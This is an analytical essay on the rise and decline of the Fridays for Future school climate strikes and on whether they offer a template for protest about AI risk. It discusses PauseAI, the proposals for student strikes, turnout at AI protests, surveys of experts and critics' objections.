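# Fridays for Future and the youth climate strikes as a template for AI-risk protest

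## How one pupil's strike became a mass movement, and how it shrank

Fridays for Future (FFF) is an international movement of school students who strike by skipping lessons, mostly on Fridays, to demand action on climate change. Most of the strikers are too young to vote. The movement grew out of a protest that Greta Thunberg, a Swedish pupil, began in August 2018. Thirteen months later, its strikes drew several million people in a single week. FFF still exists, but at a small fraction of that size. Campaigners who want mass protest against the risks of advanced AI cite its growth as a precedent, but their critics doubt that it is one.

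FFF is one part of the climate movement. Extinction Rebellion, which began in Britain in 2018, is a separate organisation, although it helped to coordinate some of the school strikes. Its members block roads and accept arrest, while FFF has mostly kept to lawful demonstrations, apart from the truancy. In June 2019, when activists from the group Ende Gelände blocked a German opencast coal mine, FFF's German branch declared its solidarity and held a legal rally nearby.

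### The strike in Stockholm

On 20 August 2018 Thunberg, who was 15 and in ninth grade, sat down outside the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, with a sign that read "Skolstrejk för klimatet" (school strike for the climate). Sweden had just had a summer of heatwaves and wildfires, and a general election was due on 9 September. She planned to stay out of school until the election and sat there every day during school hours. She has said she was inspired by teenagers in Parkland, Florida, who had set up the March for Our Lives, a protest against gun violence, after a shooting at their school. She demanded that Sweden cut its emissions in line with the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty in which governments agreed to keep global warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

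Two days before the vote, she announced that she would keep striking every Friday until Swedish policy matched the agreement. Her slogan was "Fridays for Future." The move to a weekly strike probably mattered a good deal. The protest no longer had to end with the election, and pupils could keep it up because they missed only a few lessons a week, whereas hardly any could skip school every day for long.

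### How it spread

Thunberg posted a photograph of her first day on Instagram and Twitter, and other young activists shared it. Local reporters picked up the story, which reached the foreign press within a week or so. A few people then began to copy her. By 4 September a handful of strikers were sitting outside the Dutch parliament in The Hague. A group in Berlin met outside the Bundestag each Friday from 14 September. Lilly Platt, aged 10, began on her own in the Dutch town of Zeist a week later, and in November a sixth-grader, Sophia Mathur, did the same in Sudbury, Canada.

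The first big turnout came in Australia, where about 15,000 pupils struck in 30 places on 30 November. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, called for "more learning in schools and less activism", which must have brought the strikes more coverage. In December Thunberg went to the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, and that month pupils struck in at least 270 cities. Many of these strikes were still tiny, with 12 people in London, one girl outside the UN in New York, and about 200 people in the whole of Germany on 14 December. Five weeks later, on 18 January 2019, 25,000 struck in Germany. In Brussels 3,000 marched on 10 January and 35,000 two weeks later.

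FFF had very little central control. Belgian pupils called themselves Youth for Climate and struck on Thursdays. German regional groups ran their own communications, and organisers in the United States worked state by state through the chat service Slack, using flyers and social media to reach everyone else. A global coordination group of about 150 students, including Thunberg, published an open letter before the first worldwide strike in March 2019. But teenagers needed nobody's approval to join, only a sign and a public place. The strikes in Cork and Fort William each began with one pupil alone.

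Adults had already built much of what the pupils relied on. In the United States, the campaign groups 350.org and the Sunrise Movement helped with coordination, and 350.org later organised many of the September 2019 protests. The strikers could also draw on decades of climate research, and scientists quickly backed them in large numbers. More than 3,400 in Belgium signed a letter of support in January 2019, and about 26,800, mainly from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, signed another that spring. Thunberg's invitations became more prestigious over the same months. She went to the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, appeared beside the president of the European Commission in February, and spoke at the UN Climate Action Summit in September.

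Which of these things made the movement grow is conjecture, but earlier climate strikes make it harder to credit the format. On 30 November 2015, the first day of the Paris climate conference, more than 50,000 people in over 100 countries joined a strike called by students. It had three clear demands, but no weekly movement followed. English pupils had also walked out over climate change in 2010, with little effect. By 2018 strikers could point to a signed treaty, people remembered a summer of fires, and one recognisable girl came back every Friday. Any of these, or luck, could have made the difference.

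### What the strikers asked for

Thunberg originally asked Sweden to keep the promises it had made under the Paris Agreement, not to adopt a new policy. The demand spread easily to other countries because almost every other government had signed the agreement too. In August 2019, 450 young activists from across Europe met in Lausanne and agreed on a declaration with much the same demands: keep warming below 1.5°C, make the effort fair, and follow the best available science.

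This made the strikers' position easy to defend. A 15-year-old did not have to argue for a particular carbon tax, but a minister who disagreed with her had to explain why the promise no longer counted or why the scientists were wrong. In April 2019 more than 3,000 scientists declared in the journal *Science* that the strikers' concerns were "justified and supported by the best available science".

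National branches made more specific demands. Australian strikers wanted fully renewable electricity by 2030 and no new fossil fuel projects, and pupils in Germany and Britain asked for the vote at 16. The German branch commissioned a study from the Wuppertal Institute, a research body, on how the country could become carbon neutral by 2035. But the demand they all shared was for governments to keep a commitment they had already made.

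### The peak, and who counted it

Nearly all the large turnout figures come from people with an interest in large figures.

| Date | Where | Turnout | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2018 | Stockholm | 1 | – |
| 15 March 2019 | about 125 countries | over 1 million; 1.4 million in the campaigners' own count | press and campaigners |
| 20 September 2019 | worldwide | about 4 million, of whom 1.4 million in Germany | organisers |
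| 20–27 September 2019 | worldwide | 6 million to 7.6 million | the *Guardian* (lower figure), 350.org (higher) |
| 29 November 2019 | worldwide | about 2 million | organisers |

Scholars and journalists mostly use estimates near the lower end of the range for the September week. RevDem's *Between Disruption and Renewal* (2025), an interview with two researchers on climate activism, gives 6 to 7 million participants and treats that week as the peak of the global climate movement. For Germany, Clean Energy Wire's *Youth climate movement drives public debate about policy* likewise gives a peak of up to 1.4 million.

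Estimates of the same crowd sometimes differed widely. Organisers of a strike in Aachen in June 2019 reported 40,000 people, while the police reported 10,000 to 20,000. In Paris in May 2019, an independent count found at least 14,800 people, while the organisers reported 27,000. In Montreal, city officials first estimated about 315,000 for the march of 27 September, but the mayor later accepted the organisers' figure of 500,000. Half the reported total for September 2019 would still be about three million people.

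When the movement was at its largest, a fair share of its strikers, both pupils and workers, had permission to take part. More than 2,500 Australian businesses closed or let their staff attend, Montreal's largest school board cancelled classes for 114,000 pupils, and in Vienna the demonstration counted as a school event.

### The decline

The German figures cover the longest period. Turnout fell from 1.4 million in September 2019 to about 630,000 on 29 November. In March 2023 the German branch itself counted a little over 220,000.

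The pandemic is the usual explanation for the movement's decline, and it is a good but incomplete one. Siebler, Schmidt and colleagues, who reviewed the German movement shortly before its fifth anniversary, point out that FFF's whole identity rested on mass weekly demonstrations, which Covid made impossible. In March 2020 Thunberg asked strikers to stay at home and post pictures of themselves with their signs. The Germans tried bicycle rides and art campaigns, and their leading activists turned to lobbying politicians, including Chancellor Angela Merkel. None of this brought the crowds back, and when street protests resumed they were no longer weekly.

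But turnout was falling before the virus arrived. Siebler and colleagues blame lost novelty, arguing that school strikes seemed subversive at first but stopped being news once they became mainstream. The drop between September and November 2019 fits this, although a cold Friday in late November is a poor comparison with a global week of action that organisers had spent months preparing. If they are right, the cancelled classes and friendly ministers of 2019 did the movement some harm, because truancy makes news only when somebody objects to it.

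Groups with harsher tactics then took over the headlines. Last Generation, a German group that emerged with a hunger strike during the 2021 election campaign, went on to block roads and attack artworks, which took only a handful of people. Siebler and colleagues think it filled a gap FFF had left on the streets rather than driving FFF off them, and the order of events supports them. It may still have hurt FFF's reputation. Clean Energy Wire reports that a survey by More in Common, which studies social cohesion, found that Germans' support for the climate movement as a whole had halved within two years, after the rise of the blockades. Luisa Neubauer, the best-known German FFF activist, publicly criticised Last Generation's methods, but the survey suggests that much of the public had stopped distinguishing between the two groups.

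In November 2023, a few weeks into the war in Gaza, Thunberg brought a Palestinian guest on stage at a climate protest in Amsterdam. The German branch, the largest in the movement, broke with her and with the international organisation. The Swedish branch sided with Thunberg and wrote an article with her in the *Guardian* that tied the climate cause to the protests over Gaza. The break was a serious loss because Thunberg was the movement's only internationally famous figure, and it makes a coordinated global strike harder to imagine. It cannot explain the fall in German turnout from 1.4 million to 220,000, because that had already happened by spring 2023.

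Berlin offers the clearest comparison over time, because FFF called a strike there shortly before each of two federal elections. About 20,000 people came in September 2021. Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future pre-election climate protest in Berlin attracts far fewer participants* gives a first police estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 for February 2025. Other accounts put the 2021 crowd, which Thunberg addressed, at more than 100,000, so turnout fell nearly sevenfold at the least and possibly much further. Climate had been a leading issue in the 2021 campaign, but by 2025 Germans had been through an energy crisis and a bitter dispute over the cost of replacing their heating, and the parties avoided the subject. Frieda Egeling, a spokesperson for the movement, said that "we also have to deal with multiple crises now".

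### The movement in 2026

FFF still holds protests, but in fewer places. On 13 November 2026, during the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, its protests in about 70 places in Germany drew tens of thousands of people, as Deutschlandfunk's *Aufruf zum "Klimastreik"* (2026) reported. It had held protests in more than 240 places in March 2023 and over 140 in February 2025. Hamburg drew 3,000 people, fewer than in earlier years, according to Böhm's *Klimastreiks in Hamburg und Bremen* (2026). The only figure for Berlin is a loose "at least 1,000", from the news aggregator Cedar News' *Brandenburg Berlin* (2026).

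The movement looks healthier in Austria. After a summer of record heat, FFF called strikes in Vienna and six other state capitals on 16 October. News.at's *"Fridays For Future"-Klimastreik nach Rekordhitze* (2026) gives the movement's own count for Vienna as about 10,000. That is close to the estimated 10,500 who joined the first global strike there in March 2019, but far below the 150,000 who marched across Austria that September.

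*Wie sehr fehlt Greta?* (Pascher, 2025) describes a movement that is growing up while Greta Thunberg, its former figurehead, sails to Gaza with an aid flotilla. The German branch has marched with trade unions and linked climate policy to the cost of living. Before Berlin's state election in September 2026, its activists argued that climate protection must not depend on social status (Plarre, 2026, *Fridays for Future macht mobil*).

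Researchers of the wider climate movement describe a similar change of form. In *Between Street, Court, and Reorientation*, Fünfgeld and Frerichs (2026) find that German groups are short of resources, under growing legal pressure, and more inclined to go to court. *Structured Attenuation in Climate Activism From 2016 to Early 2026 Amid Repression* (2026) argues that internationally, protest, lawsuits and local organising have all continued, but they attract less notice because they are no longer synchronised across borders.

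The central demand has fared worst. In September 2026, *UN climate report spells disaster* (shriljh1919, 2026), in the movement's own newsletter, said that the 1.5°C limit was now out of reach and that the fight was now to prevent every further fraction of a degree of warming. *Auf die Straße am 13.11.!* (JonAuer, 2026), the German call for that November's strike, eight years after the movement began, complained that governments had kept very few of their climate promises. BRF's *Fridays for Future protestiert am 13.11* reported beforehand that the strikers would demand that Germany pay out the climate aid it had pledged to the countries worst affected.

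## The case for following the school strikes

AI-risk campaigners who cite FFF are mostly thinking of its first seven months, and are encouraged by how quickly one pupil's protest grew into a worldwide strike. Many also believe that governments will not restrain AI companies until large numbers of voters demand it, and FFF shows that a warning from scientists can mobilise that many people.

### What a movement needs

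Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* applies the precedent most directly. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, wrote the article in June 2025 to explain why AI had no mass movement against it. It lists five things a movement needs, starting with a widely shared grievance. In 2025 most people were, in its words, "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it". A movement also needs a trigger event, a shock that brings many people into a cause that already has organisers, as the Chernobyl disaster did for opponents of nuclear power. AI had produced no such shock. The cause also had no leader. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's pioneers, had said he feared for humanity's survival, but news coverage had moved on to other subjects. Money was short. Some governments had begun to press the technology companies, but the industry lobbied hard and its promises were tempting.

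People had already protested over AI, sometimes with success. Hollywood's writers and actors struck in 2023, partly over scripts and digital doubles made with AI, and Google gave up its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon drone programme, after staff protested. But each protest concerned one harm to one group, and nobody had joined them into a common cause.

The article presents Thunberg first as the leader the climate movement had and AI protest lacked, then as the lone protester whose strike grew into FFF. "If a single teenager with a placard can ignite a movement", the article argues, then AI campaigners know that it can happen. That is true, but one success doesn't show how likely another is. Students had also struck over the climate in 2010 and 2015 without starting a comparable movement. The article partly concedes the point, since it also says that the climate movement spent decades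 on grassroots work before its defining moment. On that account, Thunberg's strike was closer to a trigger event than to a beginning, and AI campaigners should be building organisations now without expecting any particular protest to catch on.

Some of what was missing in June 2025 has since appeared. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page for an October 2026 protest, collects statements from the month before. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work, and to pause advanced AI development temporarily. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had written that the companies must slow down, and researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had said publicly that AI might kill everyone. By autumn 2026, the cause had some support in Congress and warnings from inside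 the industry, but it still had no public figure comparable to Greta Thunberg.

Some advocates of protest credit Extinction Rebellion, FFF and the Sunrise Movement with the strongest government action on climate in recent years. They want AI campaigners to move from petitions to marches and, if marches fail, to civil disobedience. The groups' influence on governments is much harder to establish than FFF's growth. These advocates also credit a lawful pupils' movement and a group that blocks roads with the same result, so AI campaigners can't tell from this claim which of them to copy.

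### A school strike for an AI pause

The closest proposed parallel to Thunberg's strike came in November 2026. In *What I might do if I were a high-schooler in 2027*, Nikola Jurkovic (2026), who works on reducing AI risk, imagines a pupil who publicly announces an indefinite school strike and demands an AI pause, a halt to the development of the most capable systems. Jurkovic mentions neither Thunberg nor FFF.

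The pupil would sit outside an important government building during school hours and then go home, as Thunberg did at the Riksdag. A pupil with no such building within reach could sit on the pavement in front of the school. Jurkovic's draft sign runs to about fifty words, compared with three on Thunberg's. It opens with the question "what am I learning for?" and ends with a demand to stop the race to superintelligence and "give me back my future".

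The grievance is similar too, since Thunberg has asked why she should study for a future that might not exist. If AI goes wrong, it may kill a pupil before she has a job. Jurkovic adds that if it goes right, it may do every job itself, so her education loses its purpose either way. This ties the complaint to school more closely than climate change does, because a hotter world will still need nurses and electricians. A pupil who expects to lose her career to AI also has a personal reason to strike, even if she isn't certain about extinction.

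Much of the proposal concerns what Jurkovic calls costly signals, behaviour that convinces people because it is tiresome to fake. The striker would hand out flyers, talk to passers-by about AI safety and read paperbacks on AI risk. She would not scroll on a phone or play video games, and she would ask anyone who joined her to follow the same rules. Jurkovic worries that the press will portray the striker as a lazy teenager who wants to skip school. The worry is reasonable, but the climate strikers may have benefited when Australia's prime minister made the same accusation against them.

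Jurkovic also warns that striking could hurt the pupil, who will need her qualifications if superhuman AI takes much longer to arrive than expected. She should talk to her parents first and ideally win them over. This advice is in some tension with the sign, because someone who really thought school was pointless would not care about her grades. Still, a person can fear something without being sure it will happen, and it would be irresponsible to give a 15-year-old different advice.

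FFF limited how much school students missed by striking only on Fridays. Jurkovic's indefinite strike copies Thunberg's original daily version, which hardly anyone else took up. The fallback, in which a whole class walks out at a set time, is closer to what worked. Jurkovic presents all this as a first idea and suspects that making videos about AI might reach more people than sitting outside a building, and that doing both is probably best.

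### Politicians who agree and do nothing

PauseAI, a federation of volunteer groups that Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, campaigns for an AI pause under a binding international treaty. (PauseAI US is a separate organisation.) Da Rui and Fournes make its case for protest in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, published around June 2026, by asking why good briefings on AI risk have produced so little law.

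Proponents imagine a member of the European Parliament who listens to an expert, more or less believes what she hears, and does nothing about it. To act, she would have to oppose an industry that her own government is trying to attract, ahead of colleagues who prefer to wait, and none of her voters has written to her about the issue. If she had instead seen steady signs for six months that many of them cared, and cared enough to remember it at an election, she could take the political risk of acting on the same briefing. In the first case she lacked a constituency, meaning voters who are organised around an issue and whom politicians can see and count.

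In February 2026 PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament, which eight members attended. One of them, the Belgian Green Saskia Bricmont, agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, explains such caution with an analogy from his earlier career in finance. A fund manager who loses money along with the whole market keeps his clients, while one who loses alone goes out of business. A politician who speaks up early about AI runs the same risk as the manager who loses alone, and a large movement would protect her by giving her company.

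Da Rui and Fournes build this theory on older writers on social movements, and none of it comes from the school strikes. Charles Tilly supplies the idea that political leaders judge a movement by its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Bill Moyer lists four roles that a lasting movement has to fill. PauseAI claims the role of "change agent", who organises ordinary citizens, and leaves the "rebel" to others. Mark and Paul Engler contribute the "moment of the whirlwind", a sudden surge of participation after a trigger event, which only a movement that has already organised can exploit.

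FFF would have been a good illustration for Da Rui and Fournes. In 2019 it did well on all four of Tilly's measures, with peaceful schoolchildren, one shared demand, millions of people on the streets, and a weekly strike. It fits less well with their view of organisation. PauseAI has a charter, a code of conduct and a brand licence that it can withdraw from chapters that stray, while FFF took off with almost no central control and let anybody with a sign use its name. Da Rui and Fournes also want their movement to grow as fast as possible, and they intend these controls to keep it on its subject as it spreads.

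The mechanism is plausible, and most people who have lobbied would recognise the imaginary meeting, but there is little direct evidence for it. Bricmont's reply may have been an honest account of her constraints, but politicians also say "come back with more public support" to get rid of people. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that governments agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without any strong constituency behind it, but answer that the money and rivalry driving AI are far greater. They were also writing an appeal for funds, at a time when PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years and expected to run out of money in October 2026.

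A founding director of PauseAI Australia, a maths teacher with no political connections, commented that he has been writing to politicians and meeting them since early 2025. He finds that direct contact shifts their views on extinction risk, though far too slowly. This is consistent with da Rui and Fournes's claim that persuasion works but action doesn't follow. It also suggests that a few persistent people can make some progress in a small country before any mass movement exists.

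### Whether small protests grow

PauseAI's protests have so far been small, and their defenders regard them as preparation for larger ones. They argue that protest requires no new invention or permission, and that most people will notice AI only when it threatens their own jobs. That may be too late to start organising, because the technology improves so fast. On this view, small protests are worth holding because the few dozen people who attend will know what to do when thousands want to join.

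Thane Ruthenis and Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, debated the value of small protests under *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy*, which Ruthenis posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025. Ruthenis feared that a small protest for a cause nobody had heard of would look like the work of cranks, and thought that the public had to know about the danger first. Elmore replied that "small protests are the only way to get to big protests", and that movements that seem to come from nowhere nearly always have years of organising behind them.

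Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed, based on protests he had joined over internet freedom and against Stuttgart 21, a disputed railway station in Germany. He remembered them being large almost at once, growing for about a month and then shrinking, with no long series of small demonstrations beforehand. He concluded that a protest movement that has not grown substantially for many months is "unlikely to start growing", and that starting one early therefore gains little.

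Johannes Ackva then offered a version of the argument that avoids this objection. Southern Germany had a long history of environmental protest, and the campaign against the station drew on it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germans protested in huge numbers because a strong environmental movement already existed to organise them, while hardly anyone protested in other countries. So a small group may be valuable even if it never grows by itself, provided it still exists when a shock arrives. Habryka accepted that big protests need preconditions, but thought that these are seldom small protests that gradually grow.

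FFF gives some support to each view. It stayed small for only a few months, which is closer to the pattern Habryka describes. But Thunberg's protest did not need a record of growth, because organisers and scientists were waiting for something like it and a demand already existed.

Research is of little help. *Where I am donating in 2025*, by a supporter of both PauseAI organisations, reviews the strongest studies of protest. It reports good evidence that peaceful nationwide protests work, but no reliable evidence that small ones do.

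### The turnouts so far

The record of AI-risk protest itself is short. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* covered a February 2026 march in London that PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest up to then. Local outlets covered the "Freeze AI" walkout across the United States on 20 October, including KQED in San Francisco (*‘Freeze AI Now’*, 2026) and News 12 Westchester (*Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout*, 2026).

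| Date | Protest | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | PauseAI's first | a handful | da Rui and Fournes |
| to early 2025 | PauseAI US, San Francisco | 25 to 40 each time | Elmore, in *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy* |
| summer 2025 | PauseAI, London | a few dozen | Transformer |
| February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug, London | about 300 at the peak; 500 over the whole day, by Pull the Plug's count | Transformer |
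| 20 October 2026 | walkout, outside OpenAI in San Francisco | about two dozen | KQED |
| 20 October 2026 | walkout, SUNY Purchase, a college in New York State | dozens | News 12 Westchester |

PauseAI took 33 months to grow from a handful of people to 300. FFF was well past its peak 33 months after Thunberg began her strike. Habryka believes slow growth is a bad sign, which would count against PauseAI.

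The best evidence on the other side comes from London, where turnout rose perhaps tenfold in eight months. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, told Transformer that the earlier protest had been leading up to this one, and that "this will be tiny compared to what comes next". He may be right, but the march also had a new partner, Pull the Plug. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, had set it up only a few months before to demand citizens' assemblies with legal force over AI. Many marchers came because of data centres, water use or the theft of artists' work. An alliance of that kind can enlarge a march once, so the increase doesn't show that turnout will keep growing.

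The march also suggested that a news story may do little by itself to bring people out to protest. The marchers Transformer's reporter asked had not been following Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of its models, though it was widely covered that week and he had expected everyone to bring it up.

A protest in the United States in spring 2026 points to another limit. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* reports that, despite the flyers, virtually everyone there had a personal connection with someone involved. Most already thought that AI was likely to kill everybody, and most had stayed away from earlier protests. The research that da Rui and Fournes cite would predict this. Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, and found that nearly all of them believed in the cause. Those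 who went differed from those who dropped out mainly in their experience and their ties to other volunteers. But recruiting through friends is slow when only a few people hold the belief. With FFF, strangers could read about one girl and start alone the next Friday, and each then took the idea into a school full of people who saw each other every day. No AI protest has yet had that advantage, which is probably the best reason to take Jurkovic's suggestion seriously.

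### The October walkout

The "Freeze AI" walkout came closer to the school strikes than anything before it. Its organiser, Irreplaceable, began work in August 2026, and KQED describes its founders as climate activists, civil rights leaders and officials of national unions. Irreplaceable's page lists 22 partners, including the Sunrise Movement and the Campus Climate Network. Students were to leave class on the same Tuesday in about 50 cities and campuses and call for a freeze on AI development. In Boston alone, organisers expected students from seven universities and colleges, including Harvard and MIT, to gather outside the State House, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026).

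If two or three dozen people turned out at each of the 50 sites, the national total was between 1,000 and 2,000. That is a guess from two local counts, and a big rally in Boston or New York could have made the total much higher.

Irreplaceable drew two dozen people outside OpenAI, in the city where the industry is based. That was a poor turnout for a protest that had 22 organisations behind it, a bill in Congress to point to, and a month of headlines in which AI companies' own staff talked about extinction. Small crowds in many places are not in themselves a failure, and many of FFF's strikes in December 2018 were smaller still, but nobody had organised most of those from above.

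The students' reasons also differed from those on the organiser's page. Irreplaceable emphasises the danger that AI will kill everyone. News 12 Westchester found students at SUNY Purchase who worried about entry-level jobs and about classmates who could no longer write an essay. In San Francisco, one of the signs was about water for data centres. Jurkovic's sign, on which a pupil loses her future whether AI goes wrong or right, at least covers both kinds of worry.

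The format had also lost some of its force in moving from schools to universities, because university students who miss a lecture break no law and seldom have to explain themselves. When a 15-year-old leaves her lessons, she is breaking a rule, and her head teacher, her parents and perhaps a minister have to decide what to do about it.

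## The case against the comparison, and the replies

Critics of AI-risk protest usually compare it with the climate movement as a whole or with Extinction Rebellion, and rarely mention Fridays for Future. But some of their objections apply especially to the school strikes, because the strikers mostly asked for things that scientists and governments had already agreed on.

### Expert agreement

Some critics say that PauseAI copies the outward habits of the climate movement without a scientific consensus behind it. They say passers-by who see people outside an AI company's office warning of extinction will take them for cartoon prophets of doom. They compare such a protest to an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-19th century, when physicists had barely begun to measure how gases trap heat.

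PauseAI's defenders think the late 1980s are a fairer parallel. They see the US Senate's 2023 hearings on AI as the equivalent of its 1988 hearing where the climate scientist James Hansen testified that global warming had begun. The history of climate diplomacy supports them more than they seem to have noticed. Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, three years before the UN's climate panel first concluded that humans had a "discernible" influence on the climate. So a treaty can come before a firm consensus, though the 1992 convention set no binding limits on emissions.

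The defenders add that activism helps create a consensus, because campaigners treat the issue as serious and counter the industry's attempts to obscure it. This is partly right, since campaigners can change what politicians and the public accept, but climate scientists came to agree because of measurements. If AI researchers agreed mainly because of campaigning, their agreement would be poor evidence of danger.

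This exchange took place around 2024, and experts have said a good deal since. The best-known estimates come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart. In two later studies, smaller groups answered questions about catastrophes short of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts, and Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports those of a standing panel.

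| Source | When asked | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | as bad as human extinction | 38% to 51% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | late 2025 | for example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030 | 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to reach this level under business as usual |
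| Forecasting Research | May–June 2026 | an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | median 10% if AI advances rapidly by 2030, 2% if slowly |

Other researchers have criticised the 2023 survey for treating its respondents as forecasters with special insight. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, explains in its *FAQ* that it randomly assigned differently worded questions and that the median answer was 5% or 10% each time. The result therefore doesn't depend on one loaded question, though nobody knows whether AI researchers can forecast such a thing. Leading figures in AI safety are much gloomier. In a February 2026 survey before a summit on existential risk, 59 of them gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100, but most people enter that field because they are already worried.

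Experts' recent requests are more telling. In July 2026, over 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if it ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A departing safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years above 10% (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Leading figures in the field backed the warning that September, and Paul Christiano, a veteran safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In November, Sandle (2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*) reported a survey in which more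 than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

The critics had also claimed that the public mocks the idea, but that no longer holds, at least in the United States. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk.

The mid-19th century is therefore the wrong date, but a real difference remains. Climate scientists agree about a process they have measured for decades, whereas AI researchers are guessing at the odds of something that has never happened. In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren finds the two causes very alike, down to the doom-laden language of activists such as Thunberg, but thinks the most striking difference is how poorly anyone understands what transformative AI would do. AI protesters therefore can't just tell ministers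 to listen to the scientists, as climate strikers could. They have to explain why a guess of one in ten, or one in fifty, is reason enough to stop.

PauseAI's defenders answer that no other industry is allowed to impose even a 1% risk of killing everyone. Critics object that regulators elsewhere rely on measured accident rates, and that even environmentalists hardly ever demand an immediate halt to all industry. The defenders have the stronger argument, since nobody can measure an accident rate for extinction. But their argument takes longer to explain than "listen to the science", which would be a disadvantage for a movement of schoolchildren.

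### A treaty nobody has signed

FFF asked governments to keep the Paris Agreement, whereas an AI pause needs a new and demanding agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes such a treaty, argues that halting the race would require "global coordination encompassing all relevant companies and governments".

AI protesters have no equivalent of the Paris Agreement to cite, so they can't accuse a minister of breaking her word. This weakens their argument but probably matters less to the outcome, since the governments that signed the agreement still let the 1.5°C limit slip out of reach.

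A bigger difficulty is that few governments could deliver an AI pause. Sweden can cut its own emissions whatever its neighbours do, so Thunberg was petitioning a parliament that could act on her demand. The Riksdag couldn't deliver an AI pause, since the most advanced systems come from the United States and, to a lesser extent, China. In Washington, the US Treasury already has a reply, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026): "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause".

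Da Rui and Fournes see this story as partly self-fulfilling. They point out that a Communist Party plenum called for AI safety oversight in 2024, that China's 2025 safety framework lists loss of control as a risk, and that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophe. They also mention a reported Chinese plan to spend $295 billion on data centres, which fits the Treasury's view better. PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia yet, and PauseAI US runs the campaign in the United States.

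One would-be donor gave this as the main reason for not supporting PauseAI, guessing that pressure in Washington was three times as likely as pressure in Canberra to produce a treaty. Australian volunteers answered that their country trades heavily with China and is on good terms with the United States, and that a proposal from outside the rivalry would not look like surrender by either side. One of them first gave a pause treaty a 15% chance, and by mid-2026 still put it well below 50%. These numbers are all guesses, but even the campaign's own volunteers think it will probably fail.

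AI companies, unlike governments, have made promises that campaigners can hold them to. At summits convened by the White House and in Seoul, developers volunteered to test their models and adopt safeguards. PauseAI's British chapter invoked these promises in 2025, after Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving the UK's AI Security Institute access to it. Sixty policymakers signed the chapter's open letter to Demis Hassabis, the company's head. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro, though it may have planned to do so anyway. The campaign, which relied on those signatures and some press coverage, is the closest AI campaigners have come to making FFF's kind of demand.

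The objection therefore counts against the pause more than against AI-risk protest in general. Da Rui and Fournes partly accept this. They call the pause an instrument they would drop for a better one, and say that voters organised around it would also help pass weaker safety laws. They keep it as the slogan because a crowd can't rally behind a hedged list of policies.

### Half measures and bad publicity

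Even a clumsy climate policy usually prevents some emissions, and every tonne prevented means slightly less warming. Critics of direct action against AI companies doubt that AI policy works like this. If one country stops development and another continues, the dangerous system may still get built. A badly drafted law might restrict image generators, which don't threaten human survival, or burden small research groups while the largest companies absorb the cost. One defender of protest replied that this is an argument for competent policy rather than no policy. That is true, but protesters don't draft the laws, and politicians under pressure tend to make the easiest concession.

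PauseAI replies that it seeks a treaty, "never a unilateral pause". That position is consistent, but the critics are worried about what governments will grant, whatever PauseAI asks for. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, without any mass movement behind it. The order restricted who could use the models rather than how quickly they could be developed.

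The forecasts from mid-2026 suggest that the critics nonetheless overstate the point. Forecasting Research found that the median expert thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times more likely if progress was rapid than if it was slow. Both optimists and pessimists explained that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. A policy that only slowed AI progress might therefore be worth having. But the panel compared two hypothetical scenarios and did not say whether any law could move us from one to the other.

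Protest can also do harm while winning nothing. Critics call this danger a "unilateralist's curse". When many people separately consider a blockade of OpenAI and most conclude that it would backfire, the few who disagree go ahead and everyone suffers the consequences. OpenAI's engineers might turn against safety work, opinion on AI risk might split along party lines, and the public might come to associate the issue with killer robots from films. Critics argue that one more climate blockade carries less of this risk because there have already been so many.

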